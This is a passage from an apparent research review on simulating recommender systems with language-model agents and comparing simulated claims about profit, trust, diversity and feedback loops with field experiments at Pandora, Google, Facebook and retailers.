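Bougie and colleagues also used 55 past A/B tests from a food recommendation platform. They created an agent for each person in a test, using only data from before the test began, and simulated how many pages people would visit under each strategy. ContextSim's results had a higher rank correlation with the real results than any other simulator's.

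A correlation across many tests doesn't show how often the simulator picks the better strategy. Suppose users visit about three pages in one test and about eight in another, whichever strategy is used. A simulator could reproduce that difference between tests, and so correlate well with the real results, while picking the wrong winner in both. A company would need to know how often the simulated and real winners matched.

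The most useful evidence comes from a live deployment in which Bougie and colleagues chose recommender settings with ContextSim and measured how real users responded. Users viewed 58.9% of recommended items, compared with 53.5% under settings chosen by NDCG and 52.1% under the original settings. They liked 6.12 items on average, compared with 5.52 and 5.44. The researchers give no margins of error, and the figures measure engagement rather than trust or supplier survival. Still, the researchers used the simulator to choose settings before anyone knew the outcome, which is a harder test than matching past results.

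Zhang, Dong and colleagues also present their agents as a possible substitute for A/B tests, but the "real-world" results they use for comparison are Recall and NDCG scores on held-out data. The agents rank recommenders much as this offline test does, though the study can't show whether either ranking would match one from a live test.

### Creators, sellers and item agents

Language models can also simulate suppliers. Lin and colleagues' survey covers CreAgent, a 2025 simulation of a YouTube-like platform with both user and creator agents. In Yao and colleagues' rule-based model, creators choose content to increase a numerical reward. A language-model creator can instead read how viewers responded to its last video and come up with a new one.

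*Beyond Static Testbeds* (2025) describes RecInter, a platform where likes, reviews and purchases change the product information that agents see, and merchant agents can reply. The platform reproduces brand loyalty and the Matthew effect, in which an early advantage keeps growing.

*LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) considers engagement, creators' earnings and concentration together. One experiment gives some simulated creators AI advice on what to post and when. The advice might help each creator but lead them all to chase the same trend. But if the agents run on the same language model, they may have similar ideas even without the advice, so the experiment needs a comparison group to separate the two effects.

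*Breaking User-Centric Agency* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents TriRec, a system that includes users, items and the platform. Each item's agent writes a pitch for a particular user. The agent for a CD player might emphasise sound quality to a musician and easy playback to an older person. The user's agent scores the pitches, and then the platform reorders the list with a formula that combines relevance, the item's expected clicks and the fairness of exposure.

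The TriRec experiments used four datasets with 2,000 users each. In the main test, each user received one list, made from ten items, including one they had actually chosen. Exposure accumulated from one user to the next, but no user returned for a second round, so the test can't show whether exaggerated pitches would eventually damage trust.

| Stakeholder | What Gong and colleagues measured |
|---|---|
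| User | How high the item they had really chosen ranked |
| Item | Position on the list multiplied by estimated click probability |
| Platform | Difference between current and past shares of exposure across eight popularity groups |

TriRec had a higher NDCG than every competing system on all four datasets, though on one of them its lead could have been due to chance. In a separate test with 50 candidates per user, the pitches raised by 43.6% the share of top-ranked exposure that went to items with no such exposure in the training data. Gong and colleagues also limited the pitches to facts that could be confirmed in the catalogue. On two datasets, this reduced strong exaggeration to 0.5% and 2.0% of pitches and kept about 90% of the improvement in accuracy.

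The measures of item and platform benefit are less convincing. The formula for click probability gives 50% to an item with no measured similarity to the user's interests and only 73% to a perfect match, so an item's score depends much more on its position than on how well it suits the user. The fairness measure rewards the platform for reproducing past shares of exposure, so a group of items that used to receive 2% should still receive 2%. This prevents the recommender from concentrating exposure further but treats the existing concentration as fair. The measures don't include the provider's profit.

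### Websites that rewrite their profiles

*Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows suppliers for much longer. Its simulation, WildRegistry, has 100 websites, each with a short profile of what it offers. A user's software agent reads the profiles and decides which sites to ask for documents before it can judge the documents' quality.

Guo and colleagues replayed real search requests in date order, with one round for each of 60 active days. After each round, ten of the websites could rewrite their profiles to increase their exposure, using only the records of their own past requests. Exposure was measured by how prominently a website's documents appeared in final answers. Guo and colleagues measured the outcome for users by the relevance of the selected websites, using NDCG on a scale from 0 to 100.

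| Condition | Quality of website selection | Exposure of the adaptive websites |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles stay fixed | 51.91 | 5.11 |
| Ten websites rewrite their profiles | 50.66 | 7.60 |
| Rewriting, with delivery records | 52.80 | 7.34 |

Rewriting increased the ten websites' exposure by almost half but reduced selection quality by 1.25 points. In one case, the academic network Academia.edu added to its profile that it was worth considering for requests about research and sustainability. The user's agent then selected it for a request about golf tourism in Spain, although the site's documents had repeatedly gone unused for similar requests. By the last 20 days, the profiles had almost stopped changing, so competition did not correct the problem.

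The last row adds a rule under which the platform attaches evidence of useful past answers to a website's profile and can withdraw a site that has rewritten its profile but repeatedly failed to deliver. Selection quality rose above its original level, and the adaptive websites kept about 90% of their extra exposure. At the end, the share of unsupported claims in their profiles was 44% lower than without the rule.

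Language models are especially useful for simulating behavior that is hard to specify in advance. A rule-based simulation could give each website a number for how much it exaggerates, but it would be much harder to write rules for which claims a website would invent or how another agent would interpret them. Language models are also especially useful for new items that have descriptions but no ratings yet.

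This advantage depends on what the text conveys. In *Simulating Filter Bubble on Short-video Recommender System with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), the information about each video includes its creator's popularity as a cue. According to the study, many real recommenders also use tags, categories and popularity instead of processing the video itself. But a real viewer watches the video, and might enjoy an unknown creator's joke that the tags don't capture.

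### The cost of language-model agents

Bougie and colleagues estimate that 1,000 interactions in ContextSim cost $13 to $16 and take about 1.3 hours on four graphics processors. An earlier simulator that used GPT-4o-mini cost $16 to $21 and took 10.1 hours without parallel processing.

The film-service simulation contained 610,000 decisions per run. If each decision cost as much and took as long as a ContextSim interaction, one run would cost between about $7,900 and $9,800 and take 33 days on the same hardware. All 180 runs would cost between $1.4 million and $1.8 million. Each choice by Yang and colleagues' agents probably costs much less, because it takes a single call to the language model, but the agents still made nearly 1.5 million choices in the main comparison.

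High costs discourage researchers from repeating these simulations, even though results can vary considerably between runs. Guo and colleagues repeated their 60-day simulation of profile rewriting twice. Measured against the same run with fixed profiles, selection quality fell by 1.25 points in the original simulation, 0.40 in the first repeat and 1.15 in the second. All three showed harm, but an estimate from a single run could have differed by a factor of about three.

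### Agreeable agents and uniform behaviour

Language-model agents can rate items too highly. When Zhang, Dong and colleagues recommended random films, the agents still gave the ones they watched an average of 4.0 to 4.3 stars out of five, depending on the language model. These high ratings may be partly reasonable, because agents rate only films they have chosen to watch. But Bougie and colleagues found that agents in Agent4Rec and another earlier simulator gave fewer low ratings than real MovieLens users.

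Agents that are rarely disappointed could seriously distort a simulation of trust, because a provider that recommends unsuitable but profitable films would seem to lose little by doing so.

Agents can also behave too much alike. In MovieLens data, Bougie and colleagues measured a click-through rate of 0.11 in the morning and 0.35 in the evening. The two earlier simulators produced 0.25 in every part of the day because their prompts didn't indicate the time. With ContextSim's schedules, the rates were 0.16 and 0.37. Adding context can therefore reduce the problem, though the schedules also come from a language model and may leave out people with unusual lives.

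### Famous brands and remembered ratings

A language model is trained on text about many products before the simulation starts. Bougie and colleagues tested the effect of this training by changing the brand name Neutrogena to the invented "Neutrovia" and leaving everything else about the product the same. After ten rounds, the original had 468 likes and the renamed product had 332, or 29% fewer.

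Real shoppers also prefer familiar brands, so the result may be partly realistic. But the agents' familiarity with brands comes from the language model's training text rather than from the people they represent. A small local brand could be well known to real customers but absent from that text, and the simulation would then underestimate its sales.

The language model may also have memorized some of the test data, since MovieLens ratings are public and could have been in its training data. ContextSim predicted hidden MovieLens ratings with an RMSE of 0.45 stars, about half the error of the best recommenders that Jannach and colleagues tested on MovieLens. General knowledge of the films is unlikely to explain such a low error, because people disagree about the same film. Bougie and colleagues hid later ratings from the agents, but this can't remove any ratings the model had already learned.

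### Results that change with the language model

Zhang, Dong and colleagues ran the same film simulation with three language models. The table shows what proportion of the recommended films the agents clicked, for three of the five recommenders.

| Recommender | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.3% | 8.7% | 29.1% |
| Most popular films | 30.8% | 18.9% | 45.2% |
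| DeepFM, a neural network | 44.5% | 28.9% | 54.2% |

The five recommenders rank in the same order by click rate with all three language models, but the size of the benefit depends on the model. Replacing random recommendations with DeepFM multiplies clicks by 1.9 with two of the models and by 3.3 with GPT-4o-mini. A provider could use such a simulation to choose between very different recommenders, but not to forecast revenue.

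WildRegistry shows a similar pattern over 30 days. With rewritten profiles, selection quality was about 51, 52 and 33 for the three language models. The platform's rule improved it by 1.5 to 2.3 points for each model. Gong and colleagues found little difference between five language models on one of their datasets, perhaps because their agents only ranked a short list once. Newer models may behave differently, so researchers need to repeat important comparisons when they change the model.

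### When the real consumer is a software agent

These simulations mostly use language models to imitate people, but people are also starting to let software agents shop for them. Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, expects such agents to matter mainly for purchases and bookings, because a person can delegate buying a laptop but not enjoying a film.

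A shopping agent might ask for a laptop under 1.2 kg with at least 16 hours of battery life, then compare offers from several shops. Attractive layouts and countdown timers would influence it less than they would a person. Sellers might respond by manipulating product data, much as the websites in WildRegistry rewrite their profiles. The agent could also misunderstand its owner. In Sun's example, an agent asked for "a reliable laptop for work" might buy the cheapest one with decent reviews and ignore the owner's unstated preferences about weight or brand.

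Software agents can also affect the recommendations people receive. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examines Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and finds that the agents' behaviour gives recommenders weaker signals of individual preference than human behaviour does. If a platform can't tell agents from people, the agents' activity could distort its training data and offline tests.

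Suppose a personalised recommender has an NDCG of 0.40 for people and 0.20 for agents, while a list of popular items has 0.30 for both. If 30% of the accounts in a test belong to agents, the personalised recommender averages 0.34 and beats the list. If 60% do, it averages 0.28, and the platform might replace it with the list, which serves people worse. The study suggests identifying agents' accounts and excluding them from training and testing.

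Simulating a software shopper avoids one of the main problems with simulating a person, which is making the language model resemble a human. In WildRegistry, the language model that selects websites represents another language model. The results still depend on which model the researcher uses, and the simulation would need a separate account of what the agent's owner wanted.

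## Experiments and records from real users

Experiments on real users can check some of these simulated effects, including the feedback loop. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a week-long campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

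Between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., the platform added a small bonus to the clips' ranking scores for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The bonus stopped for each user once one of the clips had appeared in their feed. The researchers followed 200,000 people, half with the bonus and half without, for about two months. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and total use rose by 2.18%. Both effects lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

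Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it collected little evidence of its mistake. The clip supplied that evidence, and the recommender then showed these people more celebrity content. Dan's farce in the earlier example illustrates the same problem.

The effect is surprisingly large for one short clip. Only 18.5% of the treated users received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the others. If the 14.75% is an average over everyone in the treatment group, the extra 16% who saw a clip must each have added, on average, viewing equal to about 91% of the average person's late-night use. People who watch at 2 a.m. use the app more than average at that hour, so the increase relative to their own habits would be smaller, but still large. Some viewers may also have developed a new interest in the celebrities,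 so the recommender may have been following a change in taste as well as correcting an old error.

*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) compares a field experiment with a simulation. The experiment ran on a platform where employers, the suppliers, offer one-off shifts and workers keep lists of favourite jobs. A new algorithm directed more recommendations towards active job templates. Exposure shifted within a month, as the simulation predicted, but the share of active jobs that workers filled did not detectably increase.

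The simulation predicts a sizeable increase over a longer period, because workers need time to build up new lists of favourites. That may be right, but a month of data isn't enough to tell a slow effect from no effect. The prediction about exposure, which came true, was also easier to get right, because the algorithm controls exposure directly, while workers decide which jobs to take.

### Trials of profit-aware recommendations

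In the film-service simulation, a provider could give profit a little weight without losing trust, but trust collapsed when the provider ignored people's tastes. In *The impact of profit incentives on the relevance of online recommendations*, Panniello, Hill and Gorgoglione (2016) ran a randomised online experiment with recommendations that took both accuracy and profit into account. These recommendations increased purchasing and did not affect customers' trust.

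*Incorporating Profit Margins into Recommender Systems* (Panniello, Gorgoglione and colleagues, 2014) compared a profit-based recommender with one that considered only the items' content. The profit-based version earned more, while usage and purchases stayed at the same level. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference in trust. Trust was higher where recommendations were more accurate and more diverse.

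These results agree with the simulation's results for its milder strategies. They are weaker evidence about long-run effects, since a survey can miss a modest loss of trust and a single survey can't show a trend. *Beyond Personalization* (2019) still describes Panniello and colleagues' work as one of the few studies to consider longer-term effects of profit-aware recommendations. It also explains that the profit-oriented recommender followed Hosanagar and colleagues' model, which balances margin against relevance. The trial therefore didn't test anything like the profit-first strategy.

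### Twenty-one months of advertising on Pandora

Much longer experiments exist on advertising load, the amount of advertising people receive. More adverts raise revenue per visit but make the visit less pleasant. A provider faces a similar trade-off when it recommends profitable items that people like less.

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analysed an experiment on about 34 million listeners to Pandora, an internet radio service. From June 2014 to April 2016, Pandora randomly assigned listeners to nine levels of advertising or a control group and kept them in the same group throughout. The table shows the lowest and highest advertising levels and the control group.

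| Group | Adverts per hour | Hours listened in the final month (control = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest adverts | 2.74 | 101.8 |
| Control | 3.63 | 100.0 |
| Most adverts | 5.02 | 97.1 |

The group assigned the most adverts received 84% more per hour than the group assigned the fewest. The figure in the paper's abstract is more than twice as many, which is closer to the planned difference than to the actual one. Pandora changed the number of adverts only in its mobile apps, and it couldn't always find a suitable advert to fill a slot.

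Each extra advert per hour reduced listening by about 2.1% in the final month. This effect grew slowly and levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. A 1% increase in advertising reduced listening by about 0.02% at first and by 0.07% by the end. Goli and colleagues conclude that a test of a month or two could have underestimated the long-run effect by a factor of three.

The short and long measurements gave different estimates of the harm, but both would probably have shown that the setting with more adverts per hour also played more adverts in total. One extra advert per hour was an increase of 27.6%, so even with listening down by 2.1%, the total number played would rise by about 25% (1.276 × 0.979 ≈ 1.25). Revenue might rise by less if advertisers paid less for the additional slots. Heavier advertising also led more people to buy the advert-free subscription, which brought in additional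 revenue. Pandora's listeners therefore became less loyal, as the simulated consumers did, but the provider's income did not obviously fall.

People mostly responded by listening on fewer days or leaving. Fewer active days accounted for 42% of the lost hours, people who didn't listen at all in the final month accounted for 40%, and shorter listening on active days accounted for 18%. The film-service simulation has no equivalent of the people who stopped listening, because its consumers can't cancel.

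A later Pandora experiment covered more than seven million people for 18 months. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that listening took more than a year to stabilise, as in the earlier experiment, but subscriptions took less than six months. A provider could therefore measure its subscription income accurately while its advertising income was still changing. In the study's calculations, giving different people different amounts of advertising could raise subscription profit by 7% without reducing advertising profit, but would lower consumers' welfare by an average of 2%. A test that measured only profit would miss this conflict between provider and consumers.

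Ordinary usage records would have been a poor substitute for the experiments. City dwellers might receive more adverts than rural listeners and also listen less, without the adverts being the cause. Goli and colleagues tried several standard statistical methods to correct for such differences. The resulting estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign, suggesting that more advertising would reduce subscriptions when the experiment showed that it increased them.

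### How Google measured learned indifference to adverts

At Google, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied ads blindness, in which people who see poor adverts become less likely to click on later ones (*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*). A long test alone can't isolate this change, because the test group is still seeing different adverts from the control group. They therefore ended the test and showed both groups the same adverts, so any remaining difference in clicking must come from what people had learned earlier.

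Suppose one group of users sees 20% more adverts than another for three months. Both groups then see the same adverts, and the first clicks on 1.8% of them while the second clicks on 2%, so the extra advertising has made the first group 10% less willing to click. At the higher load, the first group would still produce 8% more clicks than the second would at the lower load (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). If its willingness had fallen by 20%, it would produce 4% fewer (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96), and the higher load would be a mistake even though it looked profitable on the first day.

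Hohnhold and colleagues also gave the new treatment to a different random set of users each day, so they could follow the change as it happened. These users saw the same adverts as the long-term group but had almost no previous exposure to the treatment. In ten system changes they plotted, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve.

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that the relevance of past adverts and the quality of their landing pages drove the change. Google cut the advertising load on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business. They consider the idea that more adverts mean more money misguided in the long term, although short tests might support it.

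This result is closer than Pandora's to the simulated fall in profit. One likely reason is that search adverts mostly earn money when people click, so a loss of attention reduces revenue directly, while a radio advert plays even if the listener ignores it.

People also seem to respond to a bad experience after it has ended. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* used three natural experiments on Yahoo's front page, involving 10 million people. Those who saw intrusive adverts generated up to 6% less traffic, and the reduction continued over sixty days.

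### How often short tests mislead

The better strategy can look worse at first on real platforms, as it did in the invented shop example. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes several such cases, collected at a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
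| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking | After one month, activity was higher by most measures | After two years, activity was lower |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the control group |

The second row is the nearest real counterpart to a provider that sacrifices quality for immediate gain. The removed terms included some that penalised clickbait, and at first people viewed about 0.4% more posts. Sigerson and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant. People first worked harder to refine their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. This closely resembles the trust mechanism in the simulations, although Bing recommends search results rather than films.

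Most participants nevertheless considered such reversals rare. In 95% of 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Microsoft's researchers reported that they found no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Participants associated reversals with content quality, aggressive charging in games and some pricing tests.

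The simulations of profit-heavy recommendations model exactly this kind of change, so the Netflix figure is less reassuring here than for a typical adjustment to a website. A two-month test on Pandora would also have been too short. Companies usually stop tests with very bad early results, so the tests that continue are not representative of all tests.

Even when an effect doesn't reverse, a short test can misjudge its size. According to the workshop, the effect of a ranking change on a social media platform's number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that final size exponentially, a two-week test would measure only 29% of it. A provider weighing a small loss of users against a known gain in revenue could easily make the wrong choice.

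### Sales diversity in shops and on Spotify

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) reports the best-known field test of the diversity paradox, which ran for two weeks in August 2013 on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer. The analysis covered 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. Some users saw items that similar customers had viewed, others saw items that similar customers had bought, and a control group saw no recommendations.

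Both recommenders made views and purchases significantly more concentrated across the shop's product subcategories, and the version based on purchases had the larger effect. Purchases per user were about 5% higher with either recommender, so the provider had a reason to use them despite the loss of diversity.

Individual customers did not buy a narrower range. They explored new kinds of products, but similar customers explored the same ones, as in the simulations. The result for individuals is less certain than the one for total sales because the measure, a Gini coefficient, could change very little. Most buyers bought a single item, and across the shop's 963 third-level subcategories, the coefficient is 0.9990 for someone who buys from one and 0.9979 for someone who buys equally from two.

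Niche products sold more than they would have without recommendations, but popular products gained more. Suppose a niche item's sales rise from 100 to 104 while a popular item's rise from 1,000 to 1,060. The niche supplier earns more, yet its share of the two items' sales falls from 9.1% to 8.9%. A rising Gini coefficient therefore doesn't always mean that small suppliers are worse off. They may still struggle if they compete for something limited, such as warehouse shelf space.

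The experiment provides little evidence about whether concentration keeps growing. Most users visited only once during the two weeks. The recommenders retrained every three days on data from the whole website, but about 77% of the users in the experiment saw no recommendations. Most of the new data therefore came from people the recommenders had not influenced, and the feedback loop was much weaker than it would have been in a full launch.

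The result also depends on what the recommender replaces. A 2020 Spotify experiment by Holtz and colleagues found the opposite combination. Personalised podcast recommendations made each person's listening less varied but total listening more varied. Luo and colleagues cite this experiment as further evidence that the effects vary with the design. Its control group received recommendations of popular podcasts, whereas Lee and Hosanagar's received none. The direction of the effect in Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation also depended on this choice of comparison.

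Bestseller lists can also be worse for business than personalised rankings. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* describes a large randomised experiment at an online retailer, where personalised rankings led people to search and buy more than bestseller rankings did. The film-service simulation is consistent with this result.

Variety may become more valuable over time. Sigerson and colleagues cite a YouTube experiment that diversified home page recommendations for more than four months. The change increased the number of people who watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew during the test. This fits Knight's simulations, in which people tire of their favourites, although other explanations are possible.

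### Displayed ratings and changing tastes

The laboratory experiments by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues support the first step in the simulations of biased ratings. The researchers chose which prediction to display, so they can be confident that it caused the shift in people's ratings. The experiments make the rest of the feedback loop plausible, but they don't measure how long it would last or how much accuracy a real service would lose.

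Recommendations might also change what people actually like. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, present a model of this from Facebook. The recommender gives each item a score $s$, and predicts that the person will like it with probability $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The real probability is

$$\sigma(s) + \gamma\,\alpha\,r(s), \qquad r(s) = 2.33\,s\,e^{-s^2}$$

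where $\gamma$ is how easily the person's tastes change. The factor $\alpha$ is $1-\sigma(s)$ for positive scores and $\sigma(s)$ for negative ones, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.

If an item has a score of 0.5, the recommender predicts a 62% chance that Ana will like it. With $\gamma$ = 0.5, the real chance is about 79%. Ana gives more likes than predicted, so the recommender raises the score, but the higher score also makes her more likely to like the item. At a score of −0.5, the prediction is 38% and the real chance is 21%, so the score falls further. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, the only balance point is a score of zero for every item, and that this point is unstable, so a slight initial preference is enough to start the process.

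The proof assumes that Ana's taste depends on the recommender's prediction. Her liking always exceeds a positive prediction, so the prediction can never match it. If her taste shifted a little and then settled, the recommender could learn it and stop. The model shows what continued drift would do, but we would need evidence from people to know whether it occurs.

Facebook then ran a three-week test with about 37,000 people in each of two groups. For all of them, more than 25% of the videos recommended in a week had contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allow. Facebook multiplied these videos' ranking scores by 0.1 for the treatment group. That group saw progressively fewer of them than the control group, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. Facebook's own summary, *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues,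 2021), gives the increase as 2% rather than "up to" 2%.

The test is stronger evidence for the remedy than for the model. Cutting a score by 90% would reduce exposure even if nobody's taste had changed, and the researchers did not measure tastes separately. If people had come to prefer these videos, showing them fewer should probably have reduced their interactions. Interactions increased instead, which fits at least as well with a recommender that wrongly counted watching as liking as with a change in tastes. The test is still useful evidence that showing less of a heavily recommended kind of content can increase engagement, at least for three weeks.

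### Harmful strategies and missing suppliers

Companies have good reason not to run a strategy for years if they expect it to drive customers away. Sigerson and colleagues note that teams usually end tests of obviously bad changes early, which leaves more long-run evidence about good changes than bad ones. Facebook's two-year test of lower-quality rankings is an exception, but it removed only some safeguards. None of these experiments gave people purely profit-based recommendations for long enough to test whether trust collapses as it does in the simulations.

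Suppliers are largely missing from these experiments too. Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge that tests on users can't measure how a change affects advertisers and publishers, or how advertisers and publishers react to it. Lee and Hosanagar could count sales of niche products, but their two-week test was too short to show whether the makers of those products stayed in business or changed what they made.

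Another problem is interference, where the treatment given to one group affects the other. Suppose 200 workers compete for 100 shifts, and each half normally gets 50. A new recommender helps one half apply sooner, so that half gets 60 shifts and the other gets 40. The test shows an advantage of 50%. If the platform launches the recommender for everyone, the workers will still fill only 100 shifts in total.

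Interference can also hide an effect. This may have happened in Lee and Hosanagar's experiment, where untreated customers supplied most of the new data. A platform could train each group's recommender only on that group's data, but Sigerson and colleagues warn that this may create other differences between the test and the launch. For example, a recommender trained on a tenth of the users would have much less data to learn from.

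Running the test in whole cities or regions would keep many interactions within one group. Goli and colleagues point out that traditional media sometimes ran tests this way, but that the small number of areas often made the results imprecise. This method would be even harder to use on a platform with one worldwide catalogue, because a musician's listeners may live in every region.

### Simulated claims and the field evidence

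| Simulated claim | Status | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| A recommender can remain wrong about tastes it rarely tests | Supported | One boosted clip was followed by weeks of higher use (Luo and colleagues) |
| Giving profit some weight need not reduce trust | Supported, with little long-run evidence | Profit-aware trials (Panniello and colleagues) |
| Purely profit-based recommendations destroy trust and eventually reduce profit | Untested | Advertising and search experiments show related harm, but Pandora's listening fell by only a few per cent |
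| Short tests usually pick the wrong strategy for the long run, as in the invented shop | Contradicted as a general rule | Reversals are rare, but occur when content quality changes (Sigerson and colleagues) |
| Collaborative filtering concentrates sales compared with no recommendations | Supported | Two-week retail experiment (Lee and Hosanagar) |
| Repeated retraining makes concentration grow for months or years | Untested | The retail experiment was too short |
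| Displayed predictions bias ratings | Supported | Laboratory experiments |
| Biased ratings cause lasting damage to recommendations | Untested | The laboratory experiments don't follow the whole loop |
| Recommendations keep strengthening people's existing tastes | Untested | Facebook tested a remedy without measuring changes in taste |
| Neglected suppliers leave, which later harms consumers | Untested | None of these experiments followed suppliers' departures |

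## How far a simulation's results depend on its assumptions

Several claims from simulations remain untested in field experiments, including that purely profit-based recommendations eventually destroy trust. Most of the evidence for these claims comes from simulations, so it matters how well researchers have checked those simulations.

### Four kinds of check

Suppose a researcher builds a simulation of a music service. She can check it in four ways, roughly in order of difficulty:

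1. Verification: she confirms that the code does what her written description says. For example, if she sets the adoption rate to 0, switching to another recommender should not change what people play.
2. Calibration: she sets parameters from data, such as the number of songs a person plays per day.
3. Reproducing known patterns: she compares the results with facts she did not use in calibration, such as the share of plays that go to the top 100 artists.
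4. Prediction: she forecasts something that nobody has measured yet, or that she has kept out of the model.

Matching a number used in calibration is weak evidence that a model is right. In *Learning Choice Models for Simulating Users' Interactions with Recommender Systems*, Hazrati and Ricci (2022) describe how, in an earlier simulation, they adjusted the choice model until the Gini coefficient of simulated choices was close to the real one. They acknowledge that this did not properly test the choice model, because they had no record of which items people had been choosing from.

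Most of the simulations described so far include some verification and calibration but nothing further. Barlacchi and colleagues calibrated more than most, setting each person's tendency to explore from how quickly that person had tried new items in the training data. Their records of real purchases also cover the 24 months they simulated, so they could have compared simulated purchases with actual ones. Amazon's own recommender influenced the actual purchases, but the comparison would still have shown which adoption rate, if any, produced similar results.

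*From Monolith to Mosaic* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025) notes that researchers rarely check choice models against real consumption. Predictions are even rarer, although ContextSim's live deployment and the forecast of exposure on the shift-work platform are two examples.

### A one-line change that reversed a result

In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation in which Chaney and colleagues found that recommenders make people's behaviour too similar. The Chaney paper was highly detailed, but reproducing its core findings and those of one other simulation still took months of trial and error.

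Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the person the recommender identified as most similar. Winecoff and colleagues at first assumed that the pairs should have similar true tastes. The two versions differ by one line of code among hundreds, but an invented example shows why that line matters. Ana, Ben and Chloe have each watched ten films. Ana and Ben have similar tastes, but the recommender mistakenly treats Ben as similar to Chloe.

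| Pair | Films in common with ideal recommendations | Films in common with the real recommender | Excess overlap (Jaccard index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben, who have similar tastes | 6 | 3 | 0.18 − 0.43 = −0.25 |
| Ben and Chloe, whom the recommender considers similar | 1 | 7 | 0.54 − 0.05 = +0.49 |

The same viewing records can give too much or too little overlap between users, depending on how overlap is defined. Under the original definition, every recommender in the rebuilt simulation made users' behaviour more alike than the ideal recommender did. When users were paired by their true tastes, matrix factorisation and matching on item attributes made behaviour less alike than the ideal recommender did.

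Both definitions are reasonable, but they measure different things. A negative value for Ana and Ben means that the recommender failed to give two similar people the films they would both have liked. Chaney and colleagues also got a similar result when they paired users at random, which gives the original conclusion some independent support.

Definitions vary even more between papers. Winecoff and colleagues compared four simulation studies of filter bubbles, in which people see an ever narrower range of content. Two studies attributed the bubbles to the recommender and two to people's own preferences and behaviour. But some measured how much each person's consumption narrowed, others measured how alike different people became, and one also measured the gap between men and women. With so many differences, nobody can tell which assumption caused the disagreement. Aridor and colleagues' results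 agreed with Chaney and colleagues' where the two studies used similar measures.

Winecoff and colleagues want researchers to agree on a few core measures and report them alongside any new ones. They also ask for shared software and for public code, which would have let them look up how the original simulation paired its users.

### Accurate for individuals, inaccurate for the crowd

Hazrati and Ricci compared two choice models using records from an online shop for sports and health products. The shop showed 12 recommendations at the bottom of each product page and recorded both the recommendations and the clicks. The sample covers 935 customers, 5,600 products and 250,000 requests for recommendations. Customers clicked nothing about 95% of the time.

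The first model, multinomial logit, gives each item a utility $v$ based on features such as its price, brand, popularity and position. It then draws a choice at random, and the probability of choosing item $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{v_i}}{1 + \sum_{j} e^{v_j}}$$

where the sum covers the 12 recommended items and the 1 represents clicking nothing. The second model, CatBoost, combines many decision trees to predict whether the customer will click each item. If it predicts several clicks, the simulation keeps only the one with the highest confidence.

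Hazrati and Ricci simulated five months of clicks with each model, retraining it every month on its own simulated choices.

| Result | Multinomial logit | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct individual choices | 11% | 16% |
| Error in the Gini coefficient | 0.007 | 0.082 |
| Error in the share of the catalogue chosen | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Error in the average position of chosen items | 0.57 | 2.22 |

CatBoost was better at predicting individual choices but made sales far too concentrated. Suppose 60% of customers prefer one protein bar and 40% prefer another, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two groups. A model that always picks the more popular bar is right 60% of the time but assigns that bar all the sales. A model that picks at random with the correct probabilities is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but it divides sales correctly.

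An error of 0.082 is large compared with the effects researchers study with these simulations. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, an ordinary collaborative filter raised the Gini coefficient by 0.09. A poor choice model could therefore create or hide an effect of about that size.

The test was easier than a full simulation in two ways. Some features came from the whole dataset, including the months the models had to simulate. The simulated customers also saw the lists the shop had actually shown, so their clicks never affected later recommendations. Both models had these advantages, so the comparison between them is fair, but their errors could be larger in a simulation with a feedback loop.

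### One choice model for everyone

Ungruh and colleagues tested 14 choice models with five recommenders, using the ratings of 2,461 MovieLens users. They trained each recommender on one year of data and simulated the next two years in 24 rounds of 30 days. No choice model was the best match for more than 25.8% of users, so a simulation that uses one model for everyone will represent many users poorly.

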